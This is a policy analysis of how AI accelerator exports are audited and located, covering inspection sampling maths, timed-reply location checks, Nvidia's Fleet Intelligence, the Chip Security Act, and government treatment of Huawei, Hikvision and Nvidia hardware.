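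Many AI cloud companies keep their chips in rented space in other companies' data centres. SOC 2 rules let a cloud company leave its landlord's controls out of its report and refer customers to the landlord's report instead. As a result, the cloud company's auditor may never enter the building, and the landlord's auditor has no reason to check which chips are in the racks.

FedRAMP requires FIPS-validated cryptography, so the provider lists its cryptographic modules and their certificate numbers in a table. The assessor can look up each number on NIST's list, check that the certificate is active and compare the version, but does not repeat the laboratory's tests. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 do not require FIPS validation, so these audits cover it only if the company has promised it to customers or made it one of its controls.

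The modules in a FedRAMP table are often software libraries and network equipment. A provider using H100s could therefore pass long before the H100 had a certificate, as long as validated modules elsewhere did all the encryption the system relied on.

An operator could also pass all three audits while using smuggled chips. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to identify the laws that apply to them, which would include export controls. But the auditor checks that the organisation has a process for doing this, and would not normally ask for each server's shipping papers.

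### How many chips to check

Suppose an owner declares N chips, of which d are missing or fake, and an inspector checks n chips at random. The inspector's chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance of missing every bad chip. It divides the number of samples that contain only good chips by the number of all possible samples. With ten chips, two of them missing, and three checks, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain only good chips, so the inspector finds a gap 53% of the time.

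For a site with 10,000 chips, the formula gives these results:

| Missing or fake chips | Random checks for a 50% chance | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 29 |
| 100 | 69 | about 295 |
| 10 | about 670 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,500 |

Random checks easily detect bulk smuggling. If half of a site's chips are gone, five random checks will find at least one missing 97% of the time. A few missing chips are much harder to detect, but ten accelerators are of little use for training a large model.

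Several small visits are probably better than one large one. Four visits with 69 checks each give about a 94% chance of detecting that 100 chips are missing, and take slightly fewer checks in total than a single visit with 295. Later visits can also catch an owner who ships the chips out after the first one, as the smuggler in Malaysia did.

Chips usually come in servers, often eight to a server, so an inspector may find it easier to pick servers at random and check everything inside. The 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. If 100 servers each had one fake chip, checking 36 servers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 12 whole servers (96 chips) were missing, the inspector would have to check 275 for the same chance. Smugglers mostly deal in whole servers, so the larger number is more realistic.

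The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every bad chip. If fakes passed inspection half the time, the inspector would need about 590 checks instead of 295.

### Advance notice and samples the owner picks

Advance notice can make the calculation useless. An owner who knows the inspection date can bring the missing chips back or borrow some from another company, so d, the number of missing chips, is zero that day and no sample size will detect the problem.

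An audit is unreliable if the owner chooses which chips the inspector checks. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, the owner can present the other 9,900, and the inspector will have checked 99% of the inventory without finding anything wrong.

Owners can also show inspectors fake chips. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, describes a US case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse, removed labels with hair dryers and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who compared labels with a list would not have noticed. Having each chip sign a random number with its device key is a much better test, because a dummy has no key.

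An inspector needs to arrive with little or no notice and choose the sample of chips from the seller's shipping records, not the owner's inventory. If the owner has several sites, inspectors should visit them on the same day so that nobody can move the same chips from one site to the next.

### BIS inspections and the evidence of smuggling

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, visits foreign buyers to check that they still have what they bought and are using it as promised. It completed roughly 1,500 of these end-use checks worldwide in its 2023 financial year, covering all kinds of controlled goods, including machine tools and aircraft parts. In 2024 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

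Inspection capacity is small compared with the number of chips. At five minutes a chip, 295 checks take about 25 hours, and 2,590 take more than 200. One officer could do 295 checks at each of a few sites a month, but would have no time to check any other goods in the region.

AI chips are clearly being smuggled, though nobody knows how many. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China. In the same month, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, mapped several active routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

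Individual cases give some idea of the scale. According to the Washington Examiner, the Justice Department announced in March that two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, so the 600 items were probably complete servers, which would contain several times as many chips.

### Timing a chip's replies

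If chips can sign messages, an auditor can count all of them without a visit, since a computer can query 10,000 chips in minutes. The signatures show that the chips exist and can still reach the network, but not where they are. To verify location, the auditor can measure how long each chip takes to reply.

A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half that time. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds).

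Suppose a buyer has promised to keep its chips in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, could not reply in less than about 17 milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out Shenzhen and the rest of mainland China. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because that circle also includes much of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Landmarks in other cities would each give another circle, and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

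The owner cannot make a distant chip look nearby, because its reply would have to travel faster than light. The chip also cannot send its answer early, because the answer depends on a random number that arrives with the message. The owner can delay the reply, but this makes the chip look farther away than it is, which only works against the owner.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and routers add delays. A landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay caused by busy networks.

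The chip's processing time also loosens the bound. If the chip needs five milliseconds to produce a signature, the circle's radius grows by 750 km. This hardly matters for Singapore, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back in about a millisecond.

GPS would be more precise than timed replies, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds timed replies much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

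### Stolen keys and silent chips

The distance bound applies to whatever device holds the key. If an owner extracted a chip's device key and copied it to a cheap computer near the landmark, the computer would answer promptly while the chip worked in another country. Researchers have published ways to extract keys from Intel processors. Nobody appears to have done so for Nvidia GPUs, but a smuggler with thousands of chips would have a good reason to try.

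In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, which are weak evidence of how it would perform on a large fleet. If it wrongly rejected even one chip in a thousand, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms in every round of checks.

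Most smugglers would not need to steal a key, because they can disconnect the chip. If a smuggled chip never contacts a landmark, there is no timing data to show where it went. To notice that a chip has not made contact, someone needs a list of every chip and where it should be. IAPS recommends combining timed replies with a central registry of this kind.

Chips can also stop responding for legitimate reasons. If 5% of a fleet of 100,000 broke down in a year, 5,000 chips would stop responding, and a few hundred stolen ones could easily go unnoticed among them. An inspector could ask to see the broken chips, but would then have to rely on random sampling again. Some sites also keep their machines off the internet for security, so none of their chips could respond to a landmark outside the site.

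### CSET's assessment of the methods

The most careful public comparison of location checks is CSET's, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They concluded that timed replies and physical inspections are the most feasible, and that timed replies are more robust than the remaining methods. Every method has its weak point:

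| Method | How it works | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Landmark servers time a chip's signed answers | Extract the key and answer from a nearby computer |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | Bring chips back for the visit, or relabel dummies |
| Other positioning, such as GPS | A device reports its own position | Feed it false signals |
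| Inventory software | A program on the owner's machines lists the chips | Alter what the program reads or reports |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chosen chips to an inspector | Fetch those chips from wherever they are |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film in a different building |

CSET favours a central system that checks chips by timing their replies to landmarks, with inspectors following up the leads it produces. Timed replies cost less than inspections for the same result, and they become easier to justify as the number of chips grows, because a landmark can test another thousand chips at little extra expense.

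IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET called the cost of its system "feasible but non-trivial". The estimates may differ partly because CSET's system also needs inspectors and an organisation to run it.

CSET is less enthusiastic about location verification than most supporters. It expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that limit their net value and that it thinks have received too little attention. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for going ahead anyway, because even an insecure check could give BIS an early sign of trouble and so reduce the number of chips smuggled. This seems right as long as BIS treats a clean result as weak evidence. If it stopped visiting sites whose chips responded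 on time, smugglers who could extract keys would be better off than before.

A chip may pass from a distributor to a cloud company and then to a second buyer, and each seller loses track of it. CSET therefore recommends that a single entity know where every chip should be and report any that are elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

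CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. The concern is reasonable, because a chip company that finds its own customer smuggling has to report a buyer it would like to keep, and a cloud company would be reporting itself. A certified operator would have less to lose by reporting smuggling, although it would still need the chip designer's help to check signatures.

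Under CSET's proposal, companies would first choose their own method. After a testing period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or keep the choice open.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs a monitoring service that can do part of this work. In December 2025 Nvidia described it as an optional tool for spotting overheating, faults and wasted capacity, and stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence and is free.

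The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent cannot change settings, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. The service also runs an attestation check on each GPU that supports it, once a day or on request.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. Nvidia will also keep sending its own staff to customers' sites after delivery. Shortly before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had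 to join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the service establishes location. Customers can group their servers by site, but they enter the sites themselves. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and the delay in communications, which suggests some form of timed reply. The security of this method depends on details that Nvidia has not published, including whether the GPU itself signs the timed message or the agent answers for it. An agent runs on the owner's computer, so a dishonest owner could alter it.

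Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An auditor of a data centre full of H100s would have to rely on data that the owner's server passes along.

Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is probably a few per cent of the world's AI computing power at most. The new requirement will raise the number, but it applies only to neoclouds, and C4ADS found that chips also reach China through universities and trading companies. A shell company that never intends to run the chips would not install the agent. Nvidia could refuse to sell that company more chips, but the first shipment would already be gone.

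The requirement may be more of an opportunity than a burden for an honest neocloud. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia. The executive complained that customers who had passed every check now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", but would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped get approval.

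### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require anyone to verify where an exported chip is, but the Chip Security Act would. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

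The committee's version requires exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the options as facility inspections, signed company declarations and timed replies.

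These choices differ greatly in strength. A smuggler can simply lie on a declaration. On-site audits are better, but the bill calls them "periodic", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that nuclear inspectors learned long ago that inspections need to be. The objection is sound, though the wording would not stop the Commerce Department from ordering surprise visits.

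The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Rehman notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. The requirement would also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. This would protect companies from impossible demands, but it would also let a reluctant department ask for very little.

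The Chip Security Act would not increase inspections much. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That averages $2 million a year, enough for perhaps a handful of extra officers abroad.

### Industry's objections and Nvidia's private view

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put this in writing,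 and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits with other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview Nvidia announced that its own tool could verify location for BIS audits. The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. It is fairer to call tracking untested, since nobody has published a trial of any location check against an owner who was trying to defeat it.

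*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that tracking was not yet viable and could do more harm than good. Some opponents have compared tracking to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that a location check does not decrypt anything. It adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

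The reply is convincing about decryption because a timed message doesn't require access to a customer's work. But leaving the data with companies creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. A system that reassures foreign buyers about American surveillance also gives American officials less direct evidence, and the bill's supporters have not really resolved this trade-off.

### The annual defence bill

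The Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Senators moved to add it and two other chip measures to the bill in July 2026, and Beijing denounced the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman who had to consent to the plan did so on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

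The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass.

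The tracking requirements may differ from those the House committee approved in March. Negotiators softened at least one other chip measure, on exports of chipmaking equipment. If the one-year deadline survived and the president signs the bill around the end of December, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirements. It could choose timed replies, on-site audits or something weaker.

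## How governments treat certificates for hardware they cannot fully inspect

Governments generally accept certificates as evidence of competent engineering. If they distrust the vendor or its home country, they add safeguards that don't depend on testing, such as a second layer of encryption from another company, a cap on how much of the equipment an operator may install, or a ban.

### US approvals for ordinary and classified systems

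US agency heads could waive FIPS standards until the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 ended that power. Agencies must now use validated modules for sensitive unclassified information, even if an unvalidated one is better. Defence contractors that hold certain unclassified military information must do the same. Validation only makes a product eligible, and the agency must still decide whether it trusts the rest of the product and the company that made it.

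The NSA sets stricter rules for national security systems, which include every system that handles classified information. Commercial security products for these systems generally need a Common Criteria evaluation against a US-approved protection profile as well as validated cryptography. To encrypt classified information, an agency then has two main options:

- Equipment that the NSA has certified for this purpose. The NSA examines the design in detail and controls who may hold the equipment.
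- Two layers of commercial encryption, arranged according to a design that the NSA publishes. The two layers normally have to come from different manufacturers, or from one manufacturer that can show it developed them independently.

With two layers, the agency doesn't have to trust either product completely. If each layer had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the chances were independent, the chance that both had one would be 1 in 10,000. The agency would lose much of this benefit if both products contained the same chip or software library. For example, the flaw disclosed in Infineon's cryptographic library in 2017 could have affected both layers if both products used that library.

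This method suits data that travels over a network, because one device can encrypt what another has already encrypted. It works less well for an AI accelerator, which has to decrypt a model to run it. An agency with a classified model therefore depends on the chip and the guarded building around it.

### Chinese vendors in the CMVP's queue

On 26 November 2026, the modules awaiting CMVP certificates included one from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, one called Alibaba Cloud Crypto, and key-storage devices from two Beijing companies, Infosec and JN TASS, according to NIST. The CMVP was checking a laboratory's answers about the Hikvision module, and Alibaba Cloud Crypto had been waiting four days for review. The two key-storage devices were on NIST's list of modules under test.

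Hikvision's presence is the most surprising, because the CMVP is reviewing its module even though both governments behind the programme have restricted the company. Hikvision is state-owned, according to the law firm Freshfields. The US defence act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Hikvision, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, later listed the same five as "an unacceptable risk" to national security, according to SecurityWeek's *Huawei Listed Anew as Threat to US National Security*. In June 2025, Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business.

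FIPS 140-3 has no requirements about who owns the vendor or which government can give it orders, so a certificate for Hikvision would neither contradict nor lift the ban on federal purchases of its equipment. Hikvision could still show the certificate to private customers and to buyers in other countries who ask for FIPS validation.

A certificate is also poor evidence of a vendor's loyalty because the vendor can sign a different version the day after validation, and customers' devices would accept it. A vendor that expected orders from its government would therefore not need to hide anything in the version it submitted.

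The CMVP could refuse vendors from certain countries, but its staff are experts in cryptography, not in foreign ownership or intelligence law. Judging vendors separately from their products seems sensible, as long as buyers don't mistake a product's certificate for an endorsement of the company.

Other US bodies do judge the supplier. In November 2019 the FCC stopped carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei equipment, which affected rural carriers most, according to *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a Congressional Research Service report. Since 2022 the FCC has also treated threats to national security as grounds for refusing equipment authorisation, the approval that most radio devices need before sale in the United States. The FCC can therefore refuse a device because of who made it, even if it passes every radio test. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising test laboratories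 that foreign adversaries own or control. That rule affects the quality of the evidence more directly, because a dishonest laboratory can falsify a result.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The UK tried much harder than the United States to learn whether it could safely use equipment from a vendor it distrusted. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but British intelligence officials decided which products it examined, and its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

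An oversight board supervised HCSEC from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, later chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited each year whether HCSEC could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

HCSEC's staff could read Huawei's source code, build copies of operators' networks and look for vulnerabilities. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* records 38 staff and 39 product evaluations in 2018. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, and on average it did. When HCSEC moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams and Huawei both had to approve the site, where Huawei was going to keep all of its source code.

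At first the results reassured the government. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. The centre had found new problems in how Huawei developed its software.

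### Matching the reviewed code to the shipped software

Reading source code helps only if the vendor built the shipped software from that code. Telecoms equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a build process produces from source code. A slightly different tool or setting can change a binary even when the source is identical, so HCSEC couldn't just compare hashes. It aimed for what it called binary equivalence, which meant that staff would build a product from source in Banbury, compare the result with the version Huawei had released in China, and account for any differences.

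Huawei's build process made this extremely difficult. Some of its build machines still held code from earlier, unrelated builds. Some tools were obsolete, and some could produce a different output each time they ran. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of the build environments. By early 2019, Huawei had a repeatable build for one piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on software versions their networks didn't have. HCSEC had not finished checking the three other products in the pilot.

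After eight years of access to the source code, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) still could not be confident that the code it had reviewed was running in British networks. Accelerator firmware would raise the same problem, since a reviewer who reads the source still has to confirm that it compiles to the firmware whose hash the chip reports.

The board pointed out that a proven match would not have shown that the code was good. Much of it was poor, and in 2018 HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, including some that Huawei had left in place from earlier versions. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

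The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. That finding was only partly reassuring, because an intelligence agency can exploit an accidental flaw as readily as a planted one.

"Limited assurance" was a judgement about equipment already in use. Thanks to HCSEC, the NCSC understood that equipment's defects fairly well and could, in an emergency, tell Huawei what to fix. The NCSC expected new products to be harder to manage. It saw the discovery of defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. The arrangement was effective at finding problems but much less effective at getting Huawei to change how it wrote software.

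The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* states that in 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that HCSEC could match to their source code, and fixed all the vulnerabilities HCSEC had reported. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. By then, the government had decided to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks.

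### From a cap to a ban

In January 2020 the UK chose to limit Huawei instead of excluding it. NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and to give them no more than 35% of the rest of their 5G and full-fibre networks. To decide whether a vendor is high-risk, the NCSC considers its engineering quality, but also how much influence its home state has over it and whether that state might attack the UK.

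Unlike a certificate, a cap limits the damage whatever the vendor intends. The cap also kept more than one supplier in the market, which the NCSC wanted in case one failed. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the January decision as sound risk management and notes that France and Germany had similar policies.

In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer freely obtain chips it had designed, or others had made for it, using American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to either fit other companies' processors into existing products or rely on new, untested design and manufacturing tools. HCSEC would then have to examine those tools too, and the NCSC doubted it could ever recruit enough staff.

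The US sanctions list also included Huawei's British subsidiary, which HCSEC was part of, so Huawei might not have been able to send the centre products and design files legally. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list.

The UK government announced in July 2020 that operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027. In October 2022 it sent 35 operators legally binding orders, according to *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the equipment operators have removed. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects progress reports for the minister but holds no findings on whether the four main mobile companies have complied, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

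### Which reasons were technical

The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, issued in October 2022, gives its formal reasons for treating Huawei as a threat. Testing could have resolved only some of these concerns.

| Reason | Type | Could testing have resolved it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor engineering and security | Technical | Yes, if Huawei had improved |
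| Untested tools and parts after the US sanctions | Technical, with a political cause | Perhaps, with far more staff and time |
| China's power to give orders to Huawei, or to its employees without Huawei's knowledge | Political and legal | No |
| Chinese cyber-attacks on the UK | Political | No |
| Dependence on one supplier, with an estimated 44% of full-fibre and 35% of mobile access networks in 2019 | Strategic | No |

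In *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, Meyer (2020) attributed the ban more simply to pressure from the United States and from Conservative members of parliament. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, said the government had acted "because the Americans told us to do so" (Cha, *Former UK Senior Official Says US Pressure Behind Huawei 5G Equipment Ban*). Cable had left the government in 2015, so he was not speaking from first-hand knowledge of the decision.

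US pressure clearly mattered, but Cable's account doesn't explain how. The UK already knew about China's intelligence law and cyber-attacks in January 2020, when it allowed Huawei a share of up to 35%. The main change by July was the US sanctions, which made Huawei's future products much harder to evaluate. The NCSC's technical argument was therefore genuine, but it depended on sanctions that the US had imposed for its own political reasons.

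### China and the H20

China has faced a similar decision about American chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, for the Chinese market, to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The regulator gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia, according to TRT World. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) also links the summons to the proposed US law on chip tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or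 control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* states that such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

The regulator published no test results. It cited what the United States might require and what Nvidia might be able to do, not anything found in an H20. The suspicion had some basis, since much of Nvidia's firmware is secret and the NSA had previously promoted a backdoored random-number generator. But a chip that contacts Nvidia's servers when its owner runs attestation is very different from one that Nvidia can secretly switch off.

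Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to catch smugglers. The report presumably deepened Chinese distrust. No certificate for the H20's design would have ruled out such trackers, because they were not part of that design.

Nvidia could not easily have proved that its denial was true. To be convincing, it would probably have needed to set up a centre like the one in Banbury, so that Chinese experts could read the firmware's source code and check that it matched what the chips run. The experts still could not have ruled out a hidden circuit.

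China's regulators have acted before with similarly little public evidence. In May 2023 they announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. They called the risks serious but published no technical details.

### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese restrictions soon spread beyond the H20. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Two months later, officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A suspected backdoor in one model can't explain a rule that covers all foreign chips, so industrial policy had evidently become at least as important as security.

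The United States began allowing exports of the more powerful H200 to China in January 2026, on condition that an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' performance. The test measures a chip's power for the US government but does not check whether the chip is safe for a Chinese buyer to use.

Beijing kept its own restrictions in place for months. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July it was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies buy about 200,000 H200s, less than half what they had asked for. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to work towards self-sufficiency.

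The H200 and H20 are both Hopper-generation chips and share much of their security design. If Nvidia could shut down an H20 remotely, it could probably do the same to an H200. Nobody had published new evidence clearing either chip. China appears to have reconsidered because its companies needed the computing power, not because it trusted Nvidia more.

Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November 2026, even though the US government had approved sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its controls that week on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng's *Jensen Huang is back* (2026), and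 China is pushing harder to replace foreign chips with its own.

### China's own certificates

China tests cryptographic modules under its own standard, GM/T 0028. It has four levels and draws on ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard that FIPS 140-3 adopts, so Chinese and American laboratories may look for much the same tamper protection. But China uses its own algorithms, and neither country accepts the other's certificates. Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must use tested cryptographic products and have their use of them assessed.

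China's "secure and reliable" testing is a separate scheme for processors, operating systems and databases, used mainly for government purchases. Applicants reportedly must submit their development documents and source code, and evaluators weigh heavily how much of the design and production takes place in China. The first results, in December 2023, listed 18 approved processors, including some from Huawei and Phytium but none from Intel or AMD. In late 2025, AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon reportedly appeared on an official Chinese procurement list for the first time.

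China's "secure and reliable" listing depends partly on a product's security and partly on who made it and where, two judgements that the CMVP keeps separate. A flawless foreign chip would therefore probably fail. Chinese officials could reasonably defend this because the US government would find it harder to pressure or cut off a domestic vendor. But the listing is weaker evidence of technical quality, because buyers can't tell how many points a product earned for its security and how many for its origin.

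Origin is also hard to define, because a product's apparent nationality is a poor guide to where its components were designed or made. Phytium's and Huawei's approved processors use an instruction set from Arm, a British company. RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way* makes the same point about Western equipment, much of which contains Chinese parts.

### Supplier origin in the European Union

The European Union has mostly tried to keep technical certification separate from decisions about suppliers. EUCC, its version of Common Criteria, does not exclude vendors by country. In January 2020, EU governments agreed on a set of non-binding measures for 5G that included both certifying equipment and assessing each supplier's risk, taking into account the laws of its home country. By June 2023, only ten member states had used the measures to restrict high-risk suppliers, and the European Commission complained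 that this was too slow.

A government can restrict suppliers more strictly in some parts of a network than in others, as Germany has done. In 2024 it agreed with operators that they would remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In the rest of the network, operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the two companies' management software, and can leave much of their other equipment in place.

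The EU came closest to making a supplier's origin a condition of certification in its planned scheme for cloud services. Under some drafts, a cloud company could reach the highest level only if it had its headquarters in the EU and was immune to foreign governments' legal demands. France supported this, mainly because of American surveillance law. Other member states worried about losing access to the best services, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement.

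In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would make supplier restrictions binding across the EU. The Commission could identify countries that pose a risk and restrict their suppliers in 18 critical sectors. Mobile operators would have three years to remove key components supplied by the companies it lists. The proposal treats the risks these suppliers pose as non-technical, so a supplier could not escape the restrictions just by passing more tests. This is more honest than rejecting a distrusted supplier on a technical pretext.

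### What changed governments' minds

| Decision | What seems to have caused it | What would probably not have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The UK lowers its assurance about Huawei, 2018 | Flaws that HCSEC found | Promises of future investment |
| The UK bans Huawei from 5G, 2020 | US sanctions, their effect on evaluation, and political pressure | A clean review of existing products |
| The US bars federal purchases from Hikvision | Ties to the Chinese state | A FIPS certificate |
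| China restricts the H20, 2025 | Fear of American control; support for Chinese chips | Nvidia's denial |
| China reconsiders the H200, 2026 | A shortage of computing power | Not applicable |

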